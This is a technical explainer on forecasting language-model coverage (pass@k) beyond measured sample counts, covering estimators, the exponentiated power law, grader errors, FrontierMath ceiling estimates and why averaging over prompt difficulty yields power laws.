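# Extrapolating coverage curves beyond the samples actually drawn

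## Coverage, rare probabilities and the meaning of "eventually"

Coverage is the share of a set of prompts on which a language model shows a given behavior at least once in several independent tries. The behavior can be anything a grader can mark yes or no, such as a correct proof, a program that passes its tests, or an answer to a request the model should have refused. More tries can raise coverage but never lower it. Researchers measure coverage for as many tries as is practical, fit a curve to the results, and use it to predict coverage at numbers of tries nobody has run. Some of the resulting claims cover a few thousand extra samples. Others give no number and say only that, with enough tries, the model would "eventually" solve the problem or produce the dangerous output.

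### Sampling, temperature and base models

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of token v is exp(z_v / T) divided by the sum of the same expression over the whole vocabulary, where z_v is the token's score and T is a setting called the temperature. The model draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end of the text.

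A base model is a language model that has been pretrained on text but not yet trained to behave as an assistant. Post-training (instruction tuning, reinforcement learning) turns it into an assistant or a reasoner. Base and post-trained models generate text by the same procedure, so the arithmetic of repeated sampling is the same for both, though the boldest claims about what a model will "eventually" generate tend to be about base models.

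Temperature strongly affects the probability of rare outputs. If one token is 100 times as likely as another at T = 1, it is 10 billion times as likely at T = 0.2, because the ratio is raised to the power 1/T. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of temperature on Codex, a family of OpenAI models trained on public code. For a version with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 with one try per problem and 0.8 with 100. A higher temperature helps with 100 tries because it makes the attempts more varied, and only one has to succeed.

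A coverage curve therefore describes a model run in a particular way. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) add that the prompt, the cap on response length, the code that extracts the answer and the scorer also help determine the success probability, so changing any of them changes the quantity being measured.

### One prompt, then many

Take a single prompt and let p be the single-attempt probability, the chance that one sample shows the behavior. If the samples are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

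1 − (1 − p)^k.

Coverage at k samples, also called pass@k, is the average of this expression over the prompts. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the independence assumption excludes any method in which a later attempt uses information from an earlier one, such as repairing code after seeing an error message.

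Chen and colleagues show three programming problems on which their 12-billion-parameter Codex had single-attempt probabilities of success of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Coverage averaged over the three is 36% at one sample, 63% at ten, 80% at a hundred and 99.8% at a thousand. By a hundred samples the two easier problems are almost certain to be solved, so the remaining gain comes from the hardest. Averaging the three probabilities first and putting the mean into the formula would give 99% at ten samples instead of the correct 63%.

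In practice nobody knows p. The obvious fix is to estimate it by the observed success rate and plug that in, but Chen and colleagues show that the result is biased. They instead draw n samples per prompt, with n at least as large as k, count the c successes, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples, out of the n drawn, that contain no success. Averaged over prompts, this is the standard unbiased estimator of pass@k. The gain over plugging in is easy to see on the hardest of the three problems. With n = 200, the plug-in estimate of pass@100 averages about 33% over repeated experiments, while the true value is 39%. The combinatorial estimator averages exactly 39%.

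The formula is undefined when k is larger than n, because there are no groups of k samples to choose and it becomes zero divided by zero. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem and reported nothing beyond k = 100. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists independence and a reasonably large n relative to k as conditions. At k = n, the estimate for each prompt is 1 if any sample was correct and 0 otherwise. Any figure for k above n comes from a model, even if the model is never stated.

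Coverage also counts a problem as solved when nobody could have picked out the correct sample. A version of Codex trained further on standalone functions produced at least one correct program within 100 samples on 77.5% of the problems. When Chen and colleagues submitted only the sample with the highest average log-probability, it was correct on 44.5% of them.

### How long a rare behavior takes to appear

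For small p, it takes about 0.69/p samples to have an even chance of seeing the behavior (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2), and about 3/p to have a 95% chance.

| Single-attempt probability | Samples for an even chance | Samples for a 95% chance | Chance of appearing within 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,931 | about 30,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 1 million | about 693,000 | about 3 million | 1% |
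| 1 in 1 billion | 693 million | about 3 billion | 0.001% |

The largest public data sets have about ten thousand samples per prompt. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew that many for several models on mathematics and programming problems, and much of the later work reuses their samples. The last column shows that this many samples can barely distinguish between very low probabilities, because a behavior with probability one in a million and one with probability one in a billion will both almost certainly be absent.

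If 10,000 samples from a prompt all fail, p is below about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, because a p of 3 in 10,000 would produce a run that bad about 5% of the time. In general, zero successes in n samples put p below about 3/n at that confidence level. The run sets no lower bound above zero, since it is consistent with a p of one in a million, one in 10^50 or exactly zero. An even chance of seeing the behavior therefore takes at least about 2,300 samples, with no upper limit on how many it could take.

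People nonetheless treat "never seen" as "cannot". *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) examines an example from earlier work, which had sorted mathematics problems by whether a small model could learn them through reinforcement learning. The sorting rule set aside any problem that earned no reward in at least one of five training runs, which removed 218 problems. In a later evaluation with 128 samples per problem, the model solved 116 of them at least once. A model changes as it trains, so the training runs and the evaluation did not sample from one fixed p. Still, the model solved over half of the removed problems, so the rule did not measure whether a problem was impossible for it.

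### "Eventually" without a budget

There is a simple argument that every behavior will eventually appear. The exponential function is positive everywhere, so the softmax gives every token some probability, however small; *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) calls such a distribution dense. The probability of a finite string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also positive. Summing over all the strings that show the behavior gives p, the probability that a single sample shows it. Because p is positive, the probability of seeing the behavior at least once in k samples, 1 − (1 − p)^k, goes to 1 as k grows. Brown and colleagues also say that a model that gives every sequence a non-zero probability reaches perfect coverage with unlimited samples, but they add that this is useful only if coverage improves within a feasible budget.

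The argument is sound but proves almost nothing, because it doesn't depend on what the model has learned and applies equally to a network with random weights. If such a network spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it has about a 1 in 10^94 chance of writing a particular 20-token sentence on any one attempt, yet it would also write that sentence "eventually".

In Brown and colleagues' sample of grade-school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, failed only one problem on all 10,000 attempts. The answer key for that problem is wrong, because it gives an average loss of $3 per horse race when the correct figure is $3.50. By the softmax argument, the model would eventually give the key's wrong answer, and coverage would then reach 100%.

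The argument also depends on sampling from the full softmax, which many samplers don't do. The most common way to truncate the distribution is top-p (nucleus) sampling. At each step, the sampler keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, often 0.95, and gives every other token a probability of exactly zero. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives an example from GPT-2, which assigns "is" a probability of 0.96 after the words "My name". With a threshold of 0.95, the sampler keeps only "is", so it will never produce "My name was", however many samples are drawn. Low temperature can exclude more tokens, because samplers usually apply temperature before truncating, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, and a temperature below 1 raises the leading token's share.

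Truncating the sampler's token choices is less likely to rule out a behavior than a particular sentence, because there are usually many ways to show a behavior. Its p is exactly zero only if every one of those ways contains a token that the sampler has excluded at that point. This can happen for a task with few correct answers, all of them unusual for the model.

Length caps are a cruder way of making some problems impossible to solve. Brown and colleagues stopped formal proofs at 200 tokens, so a theorem whose shortest proof was longer than that had p = 0, however capable the model was. In Chakma and colleagues' experiments, a 1,024-token cap cut off 9.6% of responses and a 5,120-token cap cut off 3.2%.

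If a share s of the prompts have p = 0, coverage levels off at 1 − s, but the samples drawn may not show whether such a ceiling exists. Singh and Singh count 87 of 140 problems from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming tasks, that Llama-3-70B-Instruct never solved in Brown and colleagues' 10,000 samples per problem. If p is zero on all 87, coverage can never pass 38%. If p is instead one in 10 million on each, there is still about a 92% chance that 10,000 samples per problem would solve none of them, so the data fit both cases about equally well. In the second case, coverage would be above 99% at 50 million samples per problem.

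It is an open question which of the two is right for CodeContests, because Brown and colleagues sampled it with a top-p threshold of 0.95. They used no top-p truncation on their mathematics benchmarks, so the limit argument applies to those curves, as far as the length caps allow, but not to the CodeContests curve. The exponentiated power law, which researchers fit most often, rises to 1 by construction, so anyone who fits it assumes in advance that there is no ceiling.

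Sometimes the coverage curve has no rise to fit. Brown and colleagues also ran eight base models of the Pythia family, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on CodeContests, and none solved any problem in 10,000 samples. They suspect that Pythia saw too little code in training, which is plausible. The measured curve would be flat at zero whether the models needed a million samples to solve a problem or could never solve one.

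### More samples or more queries

An evaluation can fall short of the situation it is meant to predict in two ways, and they call for different extrapolations.

In one kind of extrapolation, the prompts stay the same and the number of samples grows. An evaluator draws n samples on each prompt and wants to predict coverage at k (pass@k), with k much larger than n. Kazdan and colleagues study this problem for a fixed budget spread over a benchmark. The forecast depends on the prompts with the smallest p, since those are still unsolved after n samples, but the samples also provide the least information about them. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that an evaluator can count the prompts whose p seems to lie between 0 and 1/n, but cannot tell where in that interval each one lies.

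In the other case, the queries change. An evaluator tries m different queries, and the deployed model will receive N different ones, perhaps with one sample each. The question is usually whether the behavior appears anywhere. Kazdan and colleagues mention systems with billions of interactions a day. A one-in-a-billion chance of some harmful output is too small for an evaluator to detect in practice by sampling a single prompt, but if every query carried that chance, a billion queries would produce at least one such output with probability 63%.

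Here the forecast depends on the queries with the largest p. Suppose one query in a million triggers the behavior every time and the rest never do. A test set of 1,000 queries will contain no triggering query with probability 99.9%. Sampling each of those 1,000 queries 10,000 times will then produce ten million results without a failure, because the failures occur only on queries outside the test set. A deployment with ten million queries would still have about ten failures on average. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake of adding prompts to a benchmark while drawing the same few samples from each. This measures coverage at that number of samples more precisely, but leaves the success probabilities of the hardest prompts as uncertain as before.

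A forecast of either kind needs a specific k or N in place of "eventually", and some reason to believe that the curve continues the same way beyond the part already measured. How well does a curve measured up to n samples, or over m queries, support a forecast for k or N?

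## Ten thousand samples per problem: the exponentiated power law

Fitting a formula to a coverage curve and treating the result as a scaling law for repeated sampling goes back to Brown and colleagues in 2024. They found that a two-parameter curve described most of the coverage they had measured. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues then published the samples for four of their five tasks in *Monkey Business*. The models are long out of date, but Schaeffer and colleagues tested forecasting methods on these samples in 2025, as did Singh and Singh in 2026.

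### Five tasks

| Task | Problems | Samples per problem | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 128 | 10,000 | The final answer matches the key |
| MATH (harder math problems) | 128 | 10,000 | The final answer matches the key |
| MiniF2F-MATH (formal proofs) | 130 | 10,000 | A proof checker accepts the proof |
| CodeContests (competitive programming) | 140 | 10,000 | The program passes every test |
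| SWE-bench Lite (real bugs from GitHub) | 300 | 250 | The project's own tests pass |

On the first four tasks, Brown and colleagues ran two post-trained models from Meta, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. SWE-bench Lite prompts were too long for Llama 3, so they used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct with a program that lets the model search and edit a codebase. Each sample on that task is a whole session of many steps, so they stopped at 250 per problem. They drew the samples for each problem independently. The temperature was 0.5 for proofs, 0.6 for the other Llama tasks and 1.6 for SWE-bench Lite, where they first tried four temperatures on 50 problems.

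Coverage rose on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, when the best system solved 43% with a single attempt. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000, which is all but two of the 128 problems. With enough attempts, each of the three models had higher coverage than GPT-4o, a stronger model, had with one. Most of the base models tested also improved with more samples.

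Repeated sampling could also be cheap. Five DeepSeek attempts per issue solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for a total of $10.80, while single attempts solved 24% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But these savings depend on having a grader that can recognize the correct attempt. On MATH, Brown and colleagues tried choosing an answer without the key, by majority vote or by a reward model (a model trained to score answers). Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the most that any of these methods improved was from 40.50% to 41.41%, while coverage rose by more than 15 points.

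### The formula and how well it fits

Brown and colleagues did not derive their formula. The technical report for GPT-4 had found that the average logarithm of a model's pass rate on coding problems followed a power law in training compute, and they tried the same kind of function on the logarithm of coverage, with the number of samples in place of compute. They write it as coverage ≈ exp(a k^b). For coverage to rise with k and stay below 100%, both a and b have to be negative, so it is clearer to write

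coverage = exp(−A k^(−b)),

with A and b positive. This is the exponentiated power law.

At one sample the formula gives exp(−A), so A sets the initial coverage, while the exponent b sets how fast the remaining failures disappear as k grows. Each tenfold increase in k divides −log(coverage) by 10^b. When coverage is high, −log(coverage) is close to the share of problems still unsolved, so with b = 0.3, ten times as many samples cut that share roughly in half.

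The curve is a stretched S when plotted against the logarithm of k. It is steepest where coverage is 1/e, or about 37%, and nearly straight for some distance on either side. This is why coverage often seems to grow by a constant amount with every doubling of the samples, a pattern that Brown and colleagues also describe. That growth can't continue indefinitely, because coverage can't exceed 100%.

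Brown and colleagues took 40 values of k, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale up to 10,000, removed duplicates, and fitted A and b with a standard curve-fitting routine. They then compared the fitted and measured curves at 100 points, also evenly spaced on the log scale, and reported the mean and standard deviation of the gap. Most of the fits were close. The clearest exception was Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH. The researchers say these laws are less exact than the laws for training, and call the evidence early but encouraging.

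The reported gaps measure how well the formula describes the data used to fit it. The 40 points extend to 10,000 samples, so no data at the high end was held out to test a forecast. The points are also not independent, because every point on a curve is computed from the same success counts. A small average gap can also hide a large error in the part of the curve that matters most for extrapolation. An error of one percentage point hardly matters at 30% coverage, but at 98% it equals half of the remaining unsolved share.

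Brown and colleagues also found that models from the same family, run on the same task, gave S-curves with similar slopes but different starting points. When they slid the curves sideways along the logarithmic axis so that all of them passed through one point, the curves nearly coincided. Sliding a curve this way only multiplies A by a constant, so the models have nearly the same b and differ mainly in A.

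If this holds, an evaluator could forecast a weak model's coverage from a strong model's curve. For example, if a small model needs 20 times as many samples as a large one to reach 50% coverage, it should also need about 20 times as many to reach 90%. An evaluator who has measured the large model up to 90% could then estimate how many samples the small model needs without drawing them. Brown and colleagues observed the similarity within a few model families but did not use it to predict a curve before measuring it.

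### From 100 samples to 10,000

Their published figures do allow a test of the formula as a forecast. Take Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH and pretend that nobody has looked beyond 100 samples. Coverage is 66.9% at 16 samples, from Singh and Singh's reanalysis, and 82.9% at 100. Two points are enough to fix two parameters:

- −ln(0.669) is 0.402 and −ln(0.829) is 0.188, so this quantity fell by a factor of 2.14 while k grew by a factor of 6.25.
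- b is therefore ln(2.14) / ln(6.25), or about 0.416.
- A is 0.402 × 16^0.416, or about 1.27.

The table sets the resulting curve, exp(−1.27 k^(−0.416)), beside a straight line in log k through the same two points.

| Samples | Straight line in log k | Exponentiated power law | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 66.9% | 66.9% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 82.9% | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 1,000 | 103% | 93.1% | 93.3% |
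| 10,000 | 123% | 97.3% | 98.4% |

The straight line passes 100% at around 710 samples. The exponentiated power law is almost exactly right at 1,000 samples and about one point too low at 10,000, which is a good forecast of coverage over a hundredfold extrapolation. It forecasts failure less well, predicting that 2.7% of the problems remain unsolved, about 1.7 times the true figure of 1.6%. That amounts to three or four unsolved problems, when there were two.

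This is only one example, and it is favorable because the coverage at 16 and 100 samples was estimated from 10,000 samples per problem. An evaluator who stopped at 100 would have had much less precise starting points. With only 100 samples per problem, luck would typically move the number of solved problems by about two in either direction. The same calculation would have predicted 96.2% coverage at 10,000 samples if the count at 100 had been two lower, and 98.1% if it had been two higher. The predicted failure rate is twice as high in the first case (3.8%) as in the second (1.9%).

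Singh and Singh also give failure rates at 16 and 1,000 samples for four combinations of model and task, along with the number of problems that the model never solved. That is enough to repeat the exercise with a shorter extrapolation, from 1,000 to 10,000. (GSM8K has 127 problems here because Brown and colleagues dropped the one with the wrong answer key before they released the data.)

| Task and model | Measured at 16 | Measured at 1,000 | Predicted at 10,000 | Measured at 10,000 |
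|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 66.9% | 93.3% | 97.4% | 98.4% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.7% | 96.9% | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 99.2% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 15.8% | 28.7% | 36.6% | 37.9% |

Every prediction is within about 1.3 points. On MATH, the formula underestimates the smaller model's coverage and overestimates the larger model's, so no simple correction would fix both. The GSM8K row is a weak test of the formula, because at 1,000 samples nearly all the remaining failure comes from a single problem, which the model solved 13 times in 10,000. None of the four rows covers MiniF2F-MATH, where the formula fitted badly even with the whole curve available.

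So on tasks where the fit is good, the formula forecasts coverage reasonably well over one or two factors of ten in the number of samples. Brown and colleagues left open why an average over many problems should behave this way.

### Why the curve always ends at 100%

For any positive b, A·k^(−b) shrinks toward zero as k grows, so coverage approaches exp(0), which is 1. Every rising curve of this form therefore approaches 100%, whatever the data, so fitting one is not evidence that the model would eventually solve every problem.

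The CodeContests curve in the last row of the table has b of about 0.095, and it predicted coverage at 10,000 samples to within two problems. The same curve reaches 90% coverage at roughly 200 trillion samples per problem, which is far beyond any practical number. The data provide no evidence about coverage at that scale. The formula assumes that the model can produce a solution to each of the 87 problems it never solved.

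To leave the question open, one could add a third parameter, L, for the ceiling:

coverage = L exp(−A k^(−b)).

The exponentiated power law is the special case in which L is fixed at 1. If L is 0.7 instead, so that 30% of the problems are impossible, a curve through the same CodeContests values at 16 and 1,000 samples predicts 35.8% at 10,000, compared with 36.6% when there is no ceiling. The predictions differ by about one problem out of 140, which is less than the error of either forecast. With unlimited samples, however, the model would solve all 140 problems if L is 1 but would still fail on 42 of them if L is 0.7.

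A ceiling is easier to detect when the curve flattens within the measured range, because the formula then fits badly. When the ceiling is well above the coverage reached so far, a good fit is no evidence against it.

### Grading errors

Even a correct curve would predict only what the grader accepts, and when one accepted sample counts as a success, a small grading error rate can greatly inflate coverage. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts one bad answer in 10,000, independently each time. This error rate is negligible when the model gets one attempt per problem. But if the model cannot solve a problem, the chance that the grader accepts at least one wrong answer is 1% over 100 samples and 63% over 10,000. With 10,000 samples per problem, an evaluator would therefore credit the model with nearly two thirds of the problems it cannot solve.

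To keep such false coverage below 1% at 10,000 samples, the grader must accept no more than about one bad answer in a million. Confirming that by inspection would require checking around three million bad answers and finding that the grader accepted none of them. Any constant error rate above zero eventually produces a false success on every problem, so coverage measured with even a slightly faulty grader approaches 100%, the same limit the formula gives.

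Brown and colleagues found real cases in three of their tasks. In GSM8K, the problem with the wrong answer key was the only one that Llama-3-70B-Instruct never got credit for. Llama-3-8B-Instruct did get credit for it, because some of its attempts gave the key's wrong answer.

They came across this error while checking by hand whether correct final answers rested on valid reasoning. They read 105 of the 8B model's correct answers on GSM8K, three per problem, and more than 90% held up. The results look different when sorted by how often the model solved the problem:

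| Model's success rate on the problem | Answers read | Valid reasoning | Invalid reasoning | Wrong answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 10–25% | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| 25–75% | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 75–100% | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 15 successes on the hardest problems, 4 were false, while none were false on the easiest. The numbers are small, and three of the four false successes come from one bad key, but a larger share of successes should be false on harder problems. If a model scores a false success once in 1,000 samples, about 0.2% of its successes are false on a problem it truly solves half the time, compared with half on a problem it truly solves only once in 1,000 samples, the kind that makes up the end of the coverage curve.

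Software tests add randomness of their own. In SWE-bench Lite, 34 of the 300 problems (11.3%) had flaky tests, meaning that the same code could pass on one run and fail on the next. For 30 of the 34, even the benchmark's own reference solution got inconsistent results. Brown and colleagues ran the tests 11 times on these problems and took a majority vote. They also recomputed the results without the 34 problems and found the same trend.

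The majority vote helps a great deal at 250 attempts but would not be enough at 10,000. If every attempt at a problem produced faulty code that passes a flaky test suite 10% of the time, a false success within 250 attempts would be practically certain with one test run per attempt. The majority vote lowers the chance of a false pass to about 3 in 10,000 per attempt, which makes the chance of at least one false pass 7% over 250 attempts and 95% over 10,000.

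Graders can also reject correct answers. Brown and colleagues took the human-written solutions in CodeContests, which are known to be correct, and ran them through the tests for the 122 problems that had solutions in Python. On 35 of the problems, at least one correct solution failed. Some problems allow several correct outputs but their tests accept only one, and some test inputs break the rules stated in the problem. On such problems, a model's correct solution passes only if it also happens to match the tests' peculiarities.

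Measured coverage rises more slowly when tests reject correct programs. If the tests accept only one in five of a model's correct programs, a rarely solved problem takes about five times as many samples to be counted as solved. If they accept none, the problem's measured success probability is zero, and the tests, rather than the model, limit how high the coverage curve can go. False acceptances raise measured coverage, and their effect gets stronger as k grows, so there is no reason to expect the two kinds of error to cancel.

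### A ceiling for GPT-5 on FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, extrapolated a coverage curve of its own and came to the opposite conclusion about the limit. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, on 290 very hard mathematics problems. These are the private problems in Tiers 1–3, the main set of the FrontierMath benchmark. Most answers are large integers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses are not much of a concern.

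| Runs | Solved at least once | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points |

Each doubling gained about one point less than the one before. If that continues, going to 64 runs adds half a point and further runs add nothing. Epoch AI rounded this to a ceiling below 50%. The total would still level off just under 50% if each gain were instead 70% of the previous one.

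But both rules assume a ceiling, just as Brown and colleagues' exponentiated power law assumes there is none. That law, fitted through the results at 8 and 32 runs, gives 48% at 64 runs, about 60% at 10,000 and 100% in the limit. Epoch AI's rule gives just under 47% at 64 runs. The two forecasts for 64 runs differ by fewer than four problems, so even doubling the number of runs might not have settled which was better. Epoch AI concedes in a note that it cannot rule out a curve that grows very slowly and without limit.

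To check whether many of the unsolved problems needed only another hundred tries, Epoch AI picked ten at random and ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each. It solved none, which rules out a large stock of such problems. The result does little to distinguish the two curves, however. The curve without a ceiling predicts that 100 more runs would solve about 11 of the 156 unsolved problems, so a random ten would include none of those 11 about half the time. The test was weaker still because Epoch AI drew the ten from problems that no other model had solved either.

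In Epoch AI's example, a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. The model therefore solves the problem about once in 1,024 attempts and needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once. Epoch AI would still call such a problem within reach, even though 132 runs have only a 12% chance of producing a success.

Epoch AI then made a looser estimate for all the models it had data on. Together they had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%, at least once. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could search the web, had 16 runs and seemed to have another 6 percentage points to gain. Epoch AI added those points, a little for GPT-5, and a guess of 6 more points for the remaining models, which gave a ceiling of 70%. It allowed for errors in 10% of the problems and concluded that the models of the time probably could not solve about 20%.

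The allowance for errors now looks too small. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update corrected 123 problems in these tiers and removed five more. Some of the corrections may not have changed the answer. But where the old answer was wrong, GPT-5 could have solved the problem on every run without getting credit, and 100 more runs would have shown no improvement. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* mentions a public problem with an error in its statement, where several models had been giving the correct answer to the problem as stated. Errors in the benchmark may therefore account for part of the apparent ceiling.

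Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% in a single run on the uncorrected problems. That equals the ceiling estimated for GPT-5 with any number of attempts. Later models scored well above 70%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on the corrected problems in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, a separate and harder set, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

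The ceiling applied to repeated runs of models from 2025, so these scores do not refute it. Testing it would take many more runs of those models on the corrected problems. The scores are relevant to a question Epoch AI raised at the time about whether future gains would come from solving the familiar 57% more reliably or from solving problems that no model had ever solved. Even if Claude Fable 5 solved every familiar problem, about 30 of its 87 points had to come from the others, including those whose answers Epoch AI had since corrected.

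## Why averaging over prompts produces a power law

Hughes and colleagues reported in 2024 that repeated attempts at prompts that models should refuse show the same pattern as Brown and colleagues' coverage curves. Neither result explained the shape. Schaeffer and colleagues offered an explanation at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025, starting from an apparent contradiction. On any single prompt, the chance that every sample fails shrinks exponentially with the number of samples, which is much faster than a power law, yet the average of that chance over many prompts follows a power law.

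### Exponential on each prompt

If each sample succeeds on a prompt with probability p, the probability that all k samples fail is (1 − p)^k, so each extra sample multiplies it by 1 − p. With p = 0.01, this probability is 37% after 100 samples, 0.004% after 1,000 and about 2 in 10^44 after 10,000. Under a power law with exponent 0.3, each tenfold increase in samples only halves the failure probability.

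Researchers usually fit −log(coverage) instead of the failure rate, but this doesn't remove the contradiction. The two are almost equal when coverage is high, so −log(coverage) on a single prompt also falls exponentially.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on 128 MATH problems that Brown and colleagues had given to the Pythia base models, and on 159 prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Each prompt's curve fell exponentially. This was almost guaranteed, because the standard estimator computes a prompt's whole curve from only the number of samples and the number of successes, and the result is nearly exponential for any prompt with at least one success.

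The contradiction disappears if the prompts differ enough in difficulty. Suppose half the prompts have p = 1/10, a quarter have p = 1/100, an eighth have p = 1/1,000, and so on without end. The table gives the probability of failure in each group after k samples.

| Single-attempt probability | Share of prompts | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 35% | 0.003% | about 0 | about 0 |
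| 1 in 100 | 25% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | about 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12.5% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.25% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| Rarer | 6.25% | about 100% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |
| **All prompts** | 100% | 64.9% | 32.9% | 16.5% | 8.2% |

Failure in each of the first four groups falls exponentially, but the average in the last row halves with each tenfold increase in k, which is a power law with exponent 0.30. Each increase nearly eliminates failure in one group, and a smaller, harder group then accounts for most of the remaining failure. By 10,000 samples, nearly all the failure comes from the hardest eighth of the prompts.

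### The two theorems

With a continuous range of difficulties, the average becomes an integral. Let f(p) be the density of the difficulty distribution, meaning how thickly the prompts are spread around each value of p. Then

failure(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1.

For large k, the factor (1 − p)^k is negligible unless p is at most a few times 1/k, and in that range it is almost equal to e^(−kp). So only the density near zero matters. Suppose that f(p) is close to C p^(b−1) there, for some positive constants C and b. Substituting u = kp gives

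failure(k) ≈ C ∫ p^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp = C k^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C Γ(b) k^(−b).

The last integral, taken from zero to infinity, is the gamma function, Γ(b). It doesn't depend on k, so the failure rate is a constant times k^(−b). *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same result with the same substitution.

The part of the distribution near p = 0 is its left tail. As p approaches zero, the density grows without limit if b is below 1, so prompts are concentrated at the hard end. The density levels off at a constant if b is 1 and falls to zero if b is above 1. Singh and Singh describe the tail by the share of prompts with p below some small x, which is proportional to x^b. This gives the rule of thumb that, for b between 0 and 1, the failure rate after k samples is between 89% and 100% of the share of prompts with p below 1/k.

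Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the relationship holds in both directions. In their theorems, "~" means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1.

- **Sufficiency.** If f(p) equals C p^(b−1) near zero, apart from an error that shrinks faster by some power of p, then −log(coverage) ~ C Γ(b) k^(−b) as k grows.
- **Necessity.** If −log(coverage) ~ A k^(−b) as k grows, and f is well behaved near zero, then f(p) ~ (A/Γ(b)) p^(b−1) as p approaches zero.

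"Well behaved" means that the density is continuous near zero and doesn't oscillate wildly there, and that no positive fraction of prompts has p = 0 exactly. The last condition excludes impossible prompts, which would keep coverage below 100% and so break the power law.

A power law that continues forever therefore requires prompts of every degree of difficulty, with single-attempt probabilities of one in a million, one in a trillion and so on, which no finite benchmark has. If the smallest p among 128 problems is above zero, the problem with that p eventually accounts for nearly all the remaining failure and the curve becomes exponential, whereas a smallest p of zero makes the curve level off. The theorems describe the wider population from which the problems come. On a fixed benchmark, the power law can hold only over a limited range of k.

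GSM8K with Llama-3-70B-Instruct is already outside that range. Singh and Singh report that every estimated p is above 0.2, except for the one problem that the model solved 13 times in 10,000. Beyond a few dozen samples, the failure rate is this problem's exponential curve divided by 127. At 10,000 samples, the failure rate is about two in a hundred million, whereas the power law fitted earlier predicted 0.1%.

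### A uniform spread and a beta distribution

The simplest example is a uniform distribution, where every p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The integral of (1 − p)^k is then exactly 1/(k + 1). The density near zero is constant, so b is 1, and doubling the number of samples roughly halves the average failure rate.

Removing the hardest 1% of the prompts makes p uniform between 0.01 and 1. The failure rate then becomes 0.99^k / (k + 1), which eventually decays exponentially.

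| Samples | Failure, p from 0 to 1 | Failure, p from 0.01 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 8.2% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0.36% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.000004% |

At ten samples, the two curves are less than a percentage point apart, and an evaluator with a few hundred prompts could easily miss the difference. At 1,000 samples, the failure rates differ by a factor of about 23,000, entirely because of one prompt in a hundred.

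A beta distribution is more flexible. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1), where α controls the shape near zero and β the shape near one. The uniform spread is the case in which both are 1. The failure rate is exactly

Γ(α + β) Γ(β + k) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + k)],

and for large k this approaches Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) times k^(−α). The exponent is α, while β affects only the constant in front. With α = 0.3 and β = 1, about 6.3% of prompts have p below 1 in 10,000, compared with 0.01% under the uniform spread. Failure after 10,000 samples is 5.7%, and cutting it in half takes about ten times as many samples.

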